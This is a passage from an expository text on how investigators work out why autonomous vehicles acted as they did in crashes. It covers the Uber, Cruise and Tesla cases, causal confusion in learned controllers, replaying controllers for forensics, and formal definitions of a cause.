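Uber's system reported no failures during its trip, and Cruise's technical report identified no hardware or software failure. A recorder that stored only fault codes would have helped little in either case. Investigators could largely explain the two crashes because each system passed readable outputs from one stage to the next, and the companies had kept those outputs.

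If Uber had kept only the raw sensor data and the brake commands, the lack of hard braking would have been consistent with three faults. The system might have failed to detect the woman, detected her but predicted that she would stay in the next lane, or predicted a collision but been waiting out its programmed one-second delay. The first fault would need better detection, the second better prediction, and the third a different emergency rule. The recorded labels and paths rule out the first and show when the faulty predictions ended and the delay began.

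These outputs are good evidence of what the controller computed, even when they describe the road wrongly. The label "side impact" was wrong for the San Francisco collision, but it helps explain why the car moved off again. Volvo's own safety equipment made a similar error in Tempe. The belt system tightened the operator's seat belt 1.7 seconds after impact because it had detected that the car might be leaving the road. NTSB concluded from the timing that the car's second contact with the pedestrian had triggered the tightening. An investigator should therefore check a label against other evidence before treating it as a fact about the scene.

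A label explains an action only if the next stage used it. In Tempe, the path predictor used the label, and Uber could state the predictor's rule because its engineers had written it. In San Francisco, the forecast of a clear lane went to the software that controlled the car's speed, so the forecast explains the acceleration even though a trained network produced it. An end-to-end system might not have produced that forecast as a separate output.

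### Two Teslas stopped on freeways

In October 2025, two Tesla drivers died after their cars stopped in freeway traffic lanes and other vehicles hit them from behind. Far less information about these crashes is public.

At about 9.25 pm on 6 October, a lorry clipped a 2020 Tesla Model 3 that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, and pushed it into a second lorry. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* linked the crash to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. A 2021 NHTSA order requires carmakers to report certain serious crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact. In this report, Tesla listed the system as "Verified Engaged", the car's movement as "Stopped" and its speed as 0 mph.

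In the other crash, just after 3 am on 31 October, a pickup truck hit a stationary 2020 Model 3 on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes a filing with the same three entries.

Electrek inferred both matches. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Electrek converted the time in the filing to local time, compared it with the police account, and then checked the city, the vehicle and the fatal outcome. Agreement on all of these makes a mistaken match unlikely, but does not amount to confirmation from Tesla.

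Tesla redacted the written narrative, the software version and the field showing whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Without the version, the public cannot tell whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. Electrek suggests two explanations for the Florida stop, and the public entries fit either one. The software might have braked for an obstacle that was not there, a known problem called phantom braking, or the driver might have had a medical emergency while the system held the car in place.

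The records also fit other explanations. "Verified Engaged" does not by itself show that the software stopped the car. In the Katy crash, the driver had also turned the software on, and only the pedal reading showed that he had overridden it. A car might also stop for one reason and remain stationary for another. To distinguish these possibilities, an investigator would need at least the brake and accelerator readings, the software's commands and the time the car stopped.

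According to the filings, Tesla holds data from the cars' crash recorders and telematics (data that a car sends to its maker). The crash recorders may not help much. If they kept only the five seconds that the older US standard requires, and the cars had been standing still for longer than that, every speed reading would be zero and the braking that stopped the cars would be missing. The telematics might cover the earlier period, but the public filings do not show how detailed that data is.

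### Missing, unexplained and undisclosed data

When nobody can say why a car acted as it did, the data may be missing, unexplained or undisclosed, and each problem needs a different remedy.

Some data are missing from logs because they were never recorded or no longer exist. In the Tempe crash, Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving, so Volvo's module recorded nothing about what the emergency braking might have done. Volvo instead simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car avoided her in 17. The NTSB also could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel, because a short communication delay had made the timing uncertain.

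A recording can look complete and still lack information that investigators need. In the Tempe videos, the woman became visible only about two seconds before impact. When investigators visited the site at the same hour on later nights, they could see considerably further than they would have expected from the video. Investigators can't recover a reading that was never recorded, although other evidence can sometimes replace it.

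Data are unexplained when investigators have them but cannot work out from them what produced the action. The switching labels in Tempe and the lost tracking in San Francisco are examples. A finer record of the same outputs would show more precisely when each change happened, but would not necessarily explain it. To explain the change, investigators need the software and the means to experiment on it.

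Undisclosed data might explain the action, but the company or agency holding them has not released them to the people asking. According to Lambert, Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its crash reports under the NHTSA order, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. The Washington Post sued for the records. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reported in April that a federal judge held Tesla's narratives and its hardware and software versions confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm. The judge did not accept that NHTSA had shown such harm for the operating-area data. The ruling supports two of the redactions in the freeway filings but leaves the third, of the operating area, open to challenge.

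Regulators may see material that the public cannot. Tesla asked NHTSA, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), to keep confidential the material it had marked in a submission about 22 reported crashes. NHTSA has also used Tesla's analysis of individual crashes in an investigation of how Tesla's cameras perform in glare and other poor visibility. The blacked-out fields therefore do not show that NHTSA lacks an explanation of the freeway stops. However, a regulator's access does not always help outsiders. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that the Dutch regulator approved FSD in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

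Companies can also report a crash late or leave out the important part. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025) after finding numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. Cruise first reported the San Francisco crash to NHTSA a day after it happened, but neither that report nor the next one, on 11 October, mentioned the dragging. Koopman notes that more than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company was briefing regulators and journalists. Cruise described it to NHTSA in a report on 2 November, after California had suspended the company's permits.

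In Katy, by contrast, Tesla's AI chief published the pedal data within three days, and they favoured the company. The undisclosed freeway data do not necessarily count against Tesla, but outsiders who rely on voluntary releases will see a selection of crashes that may not be typical.

If Tesla released all its data on the Florida stop, a brake-pedal reading might show that the driver had stopped the car. A software command to brake for a "vehicle" while the camera showed an empty road would point to phantom braking. But the data might include only camera frames of an empty road and a command to brake, with no reason recorded. Investigators would then know that the software had stopped the car, but not why.

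## Why can one log fit several reasons?

A network that steered by the grass and one that steered by the painted line would have left the same log on Pomerleau's training road. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the record fits several rules that would lead to different actions elsewhere. A more accurate recorder does not solve this problem, as a simple hypothetical crash shows.

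### Three rules for one missed stop

Suppose a car with a learned controller runs into the car ahead. Its driving log gives the gap between the two cars, whether the brake lamp of the car ahead was lit, and whether the controller braked. The lamp is lit in nearly every frame where the gap is under 20 metres, and whenever it is lit the controller brakes. Where the gap is longer, the lamp is off and the controller does not brake. At least three rules would produce this record:

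- Controller A brakes when the gap is under 20 metres.
- Controller B brakes when the lamp is lit.
- Controller C brakes only when the gap is under 20 metres and the lamp is lit.

The exception is the crash frame. The gap is 12 metres, the lamp is off, and the car does not brake.

| Gap under 20 m | Lamp lit | A | B | C | Logged action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes (many frames) |
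| No | No | Does not brake | Does not brake | Does not brake | Does not brake (many frames) |
| Yes | No | Brakes | Does not brake | Does not brake | Does not brake (the crash) |
| No | Yes | Does not brake | Brakes | Does not brake | No such frame |

The crash rules out A, which would have braked. B and C both remain possible. They differ only when a lamp is lit on a car further away, and the log has no frame showing that.

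The difference matters for the repair. Suppose an engineer adds an instruction to brake whenever the gap is under 20 metres. If the controller was C, the patched car behaves exactly like A. If it was B, the patched car also brakes for every lit lamp in the distance, and on a fast road a lorry behind may hit it.

B and C agree on one but-for question, since both would have braked if the lamp had been lit. Investigators can therefore answer a question without identifying the rule, provided that every rule that fits the log gives the same answer. But they may not have thought of every such rule. If the car ahead was the only black car in the log, a controller that failed to respond to black cars would also fit the log, and it would not have braked even with the lamp lit.

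### Counting the rules that remain

Two yes/no features can combine in four patterns. A rule assigns "brake" or "don't brake" to each pattern, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible rules. The log contains three of the four patterns, so only two of the rules, B and C, fit it.

Five yes/no features give 32 patterns and 2³² possible rules, about 4.3 billion. A log containing 12 of those patterns fixes the action for each of them and leaves the other 20 open, so 2²⁰ rules, or 1,048,576, still fit. Each new pattern in the log halves that number, but another thousand hours of driving through the same 12 patterns eliminates no rules. The problem is far worse with a camera, because even if each of the 960 pixels in Pomerleau's shrunken images could only be black or white, there would be 2⁹⁶⁰ possible images.

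If training favours simple rules, investigators can reasonably set aside most of the million rules that fit the log. Most of these are arbitrary lists of actions that nobody would expect a network to learn. Only ten of the 4.3 billion possible rules depend on exactly one feature.

A preference for simple rules narrows the possibilities, but the few rules left may include both the safe one and the dangerous one. Before the crash, A and B were equally simple. After it, simplicity favours B over C, but this is a guess based on how training usually goes, and a recall based on it would fix the wrong fault if the controller was C. What counts as simple also depends on the inputs. "Brake when the car ahead is close" is a simple rule to a person, but a network that receives pixels has to work out distance, while a lit lamp is just a bright red patch. The large area of grass beside Pomerleau's training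 road was similarly easy to detect. A preference for simple rules can therefore lead training towards the shortcut. Investigators who have the weights can learn more, because the weights determine a single rule that they can run on patterns missing from the log.

### Causal confusion

Controllers like B occur in practice, especially in imitation learning, where a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with a camera that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict the driver's braking very well from that light, even though the braking causes the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as the common cause of both the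 braking and the light. When the network takes over, only its own braking can turn on the light, so the light stays off and the car does not brake.

The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also created the same problem in five standard test tasks: two simulated control problems and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, except that some networks could also see the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. But the networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the held-back demonstrations better but played worse, so anyone choosing between the two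 kinds of network from recorded data alone would have chosen the worse player.

Only the added number differed in these experiments, so they are good evidence of what caused the failure. The evidence from driving is weaker. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier test in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which a network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that did not. But when it drove the car itself, it went only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though with a wide spread. This suggests the network was copying its own recent motion, but the recent path also contains useful information, and the network might have handled it badly for other reasons.

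Recorded demonstrations don't show how well a controller would perform if it relied on different inputs. "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes a way to find out, using a network trained to run with any subset of its inputs switched off. In Pong, where each frame was compressed to 30 numbers, there were over a billion such subsets. The network then played with different subsets, and the scores were used to work out which inputs mattered. In the two control problems, this identified the expert's true reasons within tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number in the corner.

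Researchers have since proposed many ways to prevent causal confusion in driving. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several, including randomly hiding the car's past motion during training and practising in a simulator with rewards. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still describe end-to-end models as exploiting biases in their training data, and offer another retraining method. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) tests its own remedy in a driving simulator by drawing icons along the top of each camera frame. The icons depend on the driver's action, much like the numbers de Haan and colleagues used.

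*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known cases, including cars that stay stopped because they are stopped and robots whose movements depend on the camera's position. It concludes that each case has needed its own fix and that no fix has been shown to transfer to another. It also proves that in one arrangement more data cannot help. A small network learns to correct a robot's existing controller by predicting the difference between a human operator's action, *h*, and the controller's action, *b*. If the network receives *b* as an input, it can predict *h* itself and subtract *b*. Adding this correction to the controller's action cancels *b*, so the network has to learn the operator's whole action from scratch and the existing controller contributes nothing. This solves the training problem exactly, whatever the data. The paper's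 fix is to withhold *b* from the network. With that design and two hours of human corrections, a robot's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket rose from 10% to 53%.

Ordinary driving scores reveal little about what a planner relies on, because a planner that relies on irrelevant road users and one that does not can match a recorded drive almost equally well. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a published driving planner, SparseDrive, in 81 real scenes. They deleted one detected road user at a time from the planner's internal list and measured how far the planned path moved. They used position, speed and type to decide which road users were relevant, meaning that they could physically affect the car. Relevant road users had 9.5 times as much influence on average as irrelevant ones, so the planner mostly responded to the right things. But in a typical scene, the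 most influential irrelevant road user moved the plan about as much as an average relevant one. That comparison is somewhat harsh, because it sets the largest of dozens of small effects against an average. When they removed the irrelevant road users that the planner relied on most, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's recorded path barely changed, from 0.89 to 0.96 metres.

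### PilotNet and the warped video

NVIDIA's engineers ran into the same problem unintentionally with PilotNet, a network that steered a car along a highway lane using a single camera. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested new versions in a simulator made from real video. When the simulated car drifted from the path of the car that had filmed the road, software warped each frame to show the view from the new position. The software treated the world as flat, so it distorted anything that stood up from the road, such as a lamppost.

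In mid-2019 the networks kept improving in the simulator while their driving on real roads became less stable. The clue came from recordings, included by accident, in which the human driver changed lanes. Networks trained only to stay in their lane changed lanes perfectly along with the driver. The engineers realised that the training images, which they had warped in the same way as the simulator's, had taught the networks to choose paths that minimised distortion. Distortion disappears where the human drove, so a network could follow the recorded driver without tracking the lane.

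To test this, the engineers drove the same New Jersey parkway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and ran the networks on both recordings. A network that followed the lane should take the same position both times, while one that followed the distortions should shift towards whichever side the human had taken. They scored each network's shift as a percentage of the human's shift, so a network that moved half a metre to each side when the human had moved a metre scored 50%. Their networks often scored above 50%. After they retrained the networks to aim for lane centres that people had marked by hand, instead of the path the human had driven, the scores fell below 5% and the cars drove very well on the road.

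In ordinary recordings the human stays near the middle of the lane, so following the lane and following the human produce the same path. On the two parkway drives the paths differed, and the retraining supports the diagnosis because it removed the suspected cause. An investigator studying the frames by eye could easily have missed that cause, since the effect also appeared on artificial flat scenes, where the engineers suspected it came from pixel differences too subtle for people to see.

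### Goals fit behaviour even more loosely

Investigators may also want to know what objective a controller was following, especially if it was trained with rewards. Suppose a car passes a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare. The controller may have predicted the cyclist's path accurately but given little weight to clearance, or it may have given clearance great weight but predicted the path badly. The car's movement alone cannot show which explanation is right, though a modular system's recorded prediction might.

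Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that several rewards can explain the same behaviour, even if the agent always takes the best action for its reward. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which action is best. That ambiguity is harmless, and watching the agent in enough different environments can resolve others.

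In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that the problem becomes much worse if the agent may make mistakes. They describe behaviour using a reward *R* and a planner *p*, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because *p* can return π whatever the reward is.

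Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the agent's goal either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. Some of the shortest descriptions are useless, such as a reward for doing whatever the agent in fact does. Any sensible description also has an opposite of about the same length. For example, a driver who wants to avoid pedestrians and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to hit them and always picks the worst plan for doing so. This part of the argument is not fully formal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that favours the sensible answer. But the ambiguity does not come from a shortage of data. A log with all four patterns would identify the rule in the braking example, whereas the goal here is still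 ambiguous even though Armstrong and Mindermann assume complete knowledge of the agent's policy.

They conclude that people can infer goals only by adding assumptions that observation cannot supply. They wrote about human preferences, and engineers know more about a controller, including any reward they used to train it, than anyone knows about a person. That knowledge rules out the more absurd descriptions, but it does not show that the trained network pursues that reward, and the reward may itself be wrong. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which researchers learned a reward from people's choices between pairs of movements. The learned rewards relied on the wrong features even with many comparisons.

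### Labels the steering may never have used

State labels name what the system detected, and they can help narrow down the possible reasons for a decision if the controller used them. They helped at Tempe because Uber's path predictor used them. In an end-to-end system, however, a recorded "pedestrian" may come from a side branch that the steering never used.

*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system. Its network turns the camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid of numbers, which four branches then use separately. One maps the lanes and road edges, one tracks road users and forecasts their movements, one predicts which areas they will occupy, and one plans the car's path. The planning branch receives the grid, navigation commands and data about the car's own motion, but nothing from the other three branches. Engineers can switch those three off while the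 car is driving, to save computing time, without affecting the plan. So if the tracking branch labelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, the planned path would be the same.

The label is still related to the plan, because all four branches share the grid and train together. When Weng and colleagues left out the forecasting branch during training, the collision rate between planned paths and other road users in recorded scenes rose from 0.20% to 0.60%. Learning to forecast had put useful information into the grid. A correct "pedestrian" label is therefore good evidence that the grid contained information about the pedestrian, but it doesn't show that the planning branch used it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between what a network's extra outputs can extract from its internal activity and what its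 planner uses.

Even when a planner takes input from the branch that produces the labels, it may not receive the labels themselves. In another of Weng and colleagues' experiments, the planner had no access to the grid and depended on the forecasting branch. It planned collisions at a rate of 0.97% when it received that branch's readable output, boxes around road users, and 0.14% when it received the branch's internal numbers instead. Designers therefore have a good reason to give the planner the internal numbers rather than the output a person could read. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) connects its map, tracking and occupancy branches to the planner through such internal numbers, whereas *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) builds on PARA-Drive partly because PARA-Drive's planner runs independently.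 An investigator would have to check how the particular system is wired before drawing conclusions from its labels.

Even when a recorded fact is fed directly to the controller, the log may not show why the controller acted. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model write a sheet of facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the car ahead. They gave the sheet to a trained network that chose among 32 possible paths. Removing the facts changed the network's choice in more than a third of the frames from a set of difficult scenes, so the facts did affect it. But only about half of the paths it chose with the facts were consistent with them, and having the facts did not improve its driving. A log of that system might therefore show "red light" followed by a stop even if something else caused the stop.

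Jain and colleagues also tried a hand-written check that rejected any path that contradicted the fact sheet, for instance by crossing the stop line at a red light. For each rejected path, the check could record the fact responsible, which is the kind of reason an investigator wants. The check changed the car's path in 1,221 frames, but the recorded fact matched the simulator in only 40% of them. As with Uber's labels, a false fact can still be the cause of what the car did. But the check uses only the facts that the model puts on the sheet, so a pedestrian missing from the sheet would not appear in the check's record.

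## What can replaying the recorded inputs show?

The log of the hypothetical car that failed to brake was consistent with two rules. The controller might brake for any lit brake lamp, or only for one less than 20 metres away. An investigator with a working copy of the controller could test which rule it follows by running it once on an image of a car 40 metres ahead with its brake lamp lit. To test whether the controller fails to respond to black cars, the investigator could recolour the car in the crash frame and run the controller again.

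Neither test requires anyone to know what the numbers inside the network represent, which is the best argument that investigators don't need interpretability. With the recorded input and the weights, they can replay the decision, then change one factor at a time to see what alters the action. The results come from the network that was driving rather than from a theory about it, and opposing experts in a court case can repeat every run.

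This argument holds only if investigators can run the exact controller. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigations by how much of a model the investigator can access, and uses a single incident to show how the conclusions it supports depend on that access. An investigator who can run the model can learn much more than one who can only read a log, even without seeing the model's weights.

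### What a faithful replay needs

A replay is faithful if the controller computes what it computed on the road. Several things have to match:

- The sensor data must be the numbers that the network received, not a compressed copy.
- The weights must be the ones in use that day, and so must the software around them, which crops images, discards weak detections and turns the network's outputs into commands.
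- Many controllers combine the current frame with a memory of earlier ones. Investigators need either that memory or enough of the earlier recording to rebuild it.
- Some controllers choose partly at random. To repeat a choice, investigators need the seed, the number from which the computer generated its random sequence. Without the seed, they can only run the controller many times and count how often it takes each action.
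- Messages must reach each part of the system when they originally did. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, divide driving recordings into steps of 0.08 seconds and move every message to the start of its step. This is good enough for tracing events, but in a replay it could give the planner information slightly too early.
- The arithmetic must round in the same way. In the 32-bit numbers that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, and to 1 if it adds the 1 last. Graphics processors may add in a different order from one run to the next.

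Recordings often have gaps as well. In *RVPLAYER*, Choi, Cheng and Zhang (2022) turned on two detailed logging options for a real drone flight and found that 85.6% of the log entries were missing. The drone's processor was too slow to record them all while also flying the drone.

Investigators should therefore start by running the controller on the unaltered recording and comparing its action with the logged one. If they differ, something on the list is wrong. If they match, the replay may still be using the wrong weights, because different networks can take the same action on the same frame. Comparing all the recorded outputs over several seconds is a stricter check.

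### Obtaining the controller

If each machine continues to learn after delivery, a version number no longer identifies the right weights. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to recover a machine's current network from a memory image, which is a copy of a computer's main and graphics memory at one moment. The program finds the description of the network's layers, matches each layer to its block of weights and rebuilds the network on another computer. It recovered all 30 networks tested, with up to 94 million weights each. These networks classified photographs, traffic signs and film reviews, so none was a controller.

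Investigators who recover a network's weights may still be unable to run it without the code that uses them. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose makers had added their own layers to a public image-recognition network. Investigators could recover the network's 9.3 million weights but not the code that used them, which was scattered among 59,054 functions in the drone's memory. A program called Zen picked out the 342 functions that belonged to the network and identified the public network the makers had started from. It then generated patches that turned the public version into the drone's version. In tests, Zen worked on all 21 types of model.

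A memory image can only be taken from a machine that still has power, and a wreck may have none. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by having a drone transmit changes to its network during the flight. In tests on 48 crashes in which an attacker had corrupted the network's training, the method correctly traced 95.8% to the network. Because the network was at fault in every crash, that figure does not measure how often the method would blame a sound network, although Georgia Tech reports that it also distinguished attacks from mechanical and environmental failures.

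Publishing the software would remove many of these obstacles. Comma.ai publishes the code and trained weights for openpilot, its driver-assistance software that owners add to ordinary cars. NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot (PE26007) in 2026. With the recording from a crashed car, outside experts could rerun openpilot's network on the original scene and on altered versions of it, then publish the results for others to check. Nobody outside Tesla can readily do that for the two cars that stopped on freeways.

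The recording would have to come from the owner or the company. Openpilot compresses the road video it stores, so a rerun might not exactly reproduce the controller's original output. Owners can also install versions modified by other programmers, and rerunning the official version would then test the wrong controller.

### A recording does not react

Replaying a recording gives reliable answers only until the network acts differently than it did in the recording. Suppose a car drove on at 20 m/s, and in the replay an altered image makes the network brake at 7 m/s². The braking car would have been 3.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 14 metres behind after two, but the recorded frames still show the view from the recorded position. To continue, investigators need a simulator that generates new frames and models how other road users would have responded.

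Choi and colleagues explain the problem for drones. A drone's sensor readings combine the effects of the wind with those of its own motors, so replaying the readings can reproduce a crash but cannot show what a different motor command would have done. Their program, RVPlayer, separates the two by calculating how the drone should have moved in still air and treating the rest as an outside disturbance:

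*d* ≈ *ṡ* − (*F*(*s*) + *G*(*s*)*u*)

Here *s* is the drone's state (its position, speed and tilt), *ṡ* is how fast that state is changing, and *u* is the command to the motors. *F* gives the expected motion without any command, and *G* gives the effect of the command. In the simulator, RVPlayer reapplies the recorded disturbances while investigators change something else.

In one test, an attacker changes how strongly a delivery drone corrects its horizontal speed, raising the setting from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone flies normally for several days, then crashes when it has to turn sharply in a gust. In the simulated replay, undoing this change prevents the crash, and so does removing the wind, but undoing an unrelated change does not. The replay therefore shows that the crash needed both the new setting and the wind. Choi and colleagues call the setting the root cause and the wind the trigger.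 This is sensible because a delivery drone ought to cope with gusts, but the distinction comes from that expectation about drones, not from the replay.

They also checked their simulator against real flights, which few such studies do. They flew a drone five times with each of several combinations of settings and found that the simulated flights closely matched the real ones.

Cars are harder to simulate because they have to deal with other vehicles and pedestrians. Their influence is much harder to extract from a recording and reapply than the push of the wind, according to *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024). A pedestrian may also stop or run when a car brakes. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed that the woman would keep walking in a straight line at a constant speed. According to the NTSB, the car missed her in 17 versions by slowing down, without having to stop, so that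 she walked clear before it arrived. If she had frozen at the sight of the car, some of those 17 might have ended in a collision.

### Programs that search for the cause

Trying every possible change by hand would take too long, so researchers have written programs to narrow the search. In *From Control Model to Program*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) investigated ten drone accidents caused by real bugs in ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot. Their program, Mayday, makes the autopilot record which parts of its code run during the flight. After an accident, it finds the control loop that went wrong first and follows the record back to a small piece of code containing the bug. This method suits hand-written software, but a typical neural network carries out the same multiplications and additions on every frame, whether or not it recognises a pedestrian. A list of the code that ran would therefore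 reveal little about the network's decision.

ACAV, a program by Sun and colleagues, analyzes recordings from modular driving systems. It compares each prediction with what happened in later frames. If the system predicted that another car would turn off but it drove straight on, ACAV reports a wrong prediction. If the predictions were right, it checks the plan, and then whether the car followed the plan. It found causes in 103 of 110 simulated crashes of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and the seven it missed were minor scrapes. But all the crashes happened in simulated rain or snow, and ACAV listed loss of control among the causes of all 103, so an engineer learns little from that finding about any one crash.

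Sun and colleagues then planted faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 more crashes. ACAV was correct for 96.44% of the crashes with a prediction fault and 85.73% of those with a planning fault. It had trouble when several causes coincided. In one example, a planted fault made the car overtake any vehicle near it, and in 15 crashes the extra speed also made the car skid. ACAV can report that a wrong prediction preceded a crash, but it cannot test whether the right prediction would have prevented the crash, because it does not rerun anything.

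ROCAS, by Feng and colleagues, does rerun the controller, in a simulator. It works in three steps:

1. It changes the surroundings, looking for the smallest change that prevents the accident but leaves the drive up to that point nearly the same. Without the second condition, bringing all the traffic to a halt would count as a solution.
2. It compares the messages between modules in the accident with those in the accident-free version, and selects the module whose messages diverged first.
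3. It searches that module's settings for a small change that also prevents the accident.

Feng and colleagues tried ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, involving Apollo and a research system called LAV. ROCAS identified a setting for ten of the types. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and starting by picking out one module cut the search by 85.8% on average. A search through all the modules found nothing in 12 hours.

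A trained network was directly involved in one type of accident. A car running LAV stopped without warning in a roundabout. LAV uses a network to estimate the probability that the car should brake, based on the camera image, and hand-written code applies the brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. With a red truck ahead, the estimate stayed around 0.2. When ROCAS removed the truck, the car drove on. Raising the threshold to 0.5 also prevented the stop, but raising the maximum speed did not.

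Removing the truck answers the but-for question about the stop very well. Feng and colleagues add that the truck shared features with a red traffic light. That is plausible, but removing the truck removes its shape, size and position along with its colour. Repainting it, which ROCAS can do, would have been a better test of the colour.

Similarly, changing a setting can prevent an accident even if the original setting was not the fault that caused it. In another case, LAV stopped for a traffic light that did not apply to it, and ROCAS prevented the stop by raising the same threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With that setting, the car would stop for a real red light only if the network detected it with near certainty. Feng and colleagues found that the cars did better with the changed settings on 200 slight variations of the original scenes, but such similar scenes are a weak test of how the cars would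 behave elsewhere.

ROCAS also depends on the system having modules. Feng and colleagues say that for an end-to-end system, it could identify the object that triggered the accident but not a faulty module or setting.

| Program | Systems in the tests | Does it rerun the controller? | Did the tests involve trained networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayday (Kim and colleagues) | Drone autopilot with real bugs | No | No |
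| RVPlayer (Choi and colleagues) | Drones, small ground vehicles and recorded car journeys | Yes, in a simulator | No |
| ACAV (Sun and colleagues) | Apollo in a simulator | No | Apollo contains some, but the planted faults were in ordinary code |
| ROCAS (Feng and colleagues) | Apollo and LAV in simulators | Yes | Yes, as parts of modular systems |
| AI Psychiatry (Oygenblik and colleagues) | Image, traffic-sign and text classifiers | Yes, on another computer | Yes, but none that drove |

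### The Tempe data on newer software

After the Tempe crash, Uber had real sensor data from a fatal accident and the software that had processed it, which these researchers lacked. It ran the data through a later version of the software. Fortune (2019) reports, citing the NTSB, that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The car was then about 80 metres from her. Steady braking at about 2.5 m/s², far below the system's limit of 7 m/s², would have stopped it in that distance.

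This is good evidence that Uber had repaired the software, at least for this scene. It is much weaker evidence of why the original software failed, because Uber had changed several things at once. The NTSB mentions changes to how the system combined sensor data, how it predicted paths and how it responded to emergencies. Any one of these might account for most of the improvement.

To isolate the original cause, Uber would have had to rerun version 2018.071.3p1, the software in the car, and then run it again with a single change. If that version had braked in time when it kept the woman's earlier positions, discarding them would have been a but-for cause of the crash. The rerun with newer software does help explain the changing labels, however. The newer software could identify her from the same data, so the sensors had captured enough information, and the fault lay in how the old software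 used it. That inference is weaker if Uber had adjusted the newer software to handle this recording.

### When changing one thing at a time fails

Suppose investigators have ten candidate factors, such as a truck, low sun and a wet road, each of which they can include or leave out. Testing all 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations at 30 seconds per simulated run takes about eight and a half hours. With twenty factors, it takes almost a year. Removing one factor at a time needs only ten runs for ten factors, but it can give the wrong answer.

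In a hypothetical case, LAV's network gives a braking estimate of 0.02 on an empty road, a red truck adds 0.15 and sun glare adds 0.12. With both present, the estimate is 0.29, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the car brakes. It would still brake without the truck (0.14) or without the glare (0.17), so by the but-for test, neither is a cause. Yet with neither present, the car would not have braked.

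The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a remedy in 2005. In simplified form, a factor caused an outcome if both occurred and the other factors can be set so that the outcome occurs with the factor and does not occur without it. The cause must also include nothing unnecessary. If investigators set the glare to absent, the car brakes with the truck and does not brake without it, so the truck was a cause. By the same reasoning, the glare was also a cause.

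Halpern's later, stricter version lets investigators fix other factors only at the values they actually had. Under it, the truck and the glare are two parts of one cause. It also handles backup systems. Suppose a network braked needlessly, but a separate emergency system would have braked a moment later if the network had not. Removing only the network's command would not prevent the stop. But the emergency system did not actually act, so investigators may hold it inactive, and the stop then depends on the network.

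Once investigators know how the controller responds to each relevant combination of factors, these definitions determine what counts as a cause. Investigators still need the same number of runs, and those runs can't test the effect of a factor missing from their list.

### Edited images and overlooked factors

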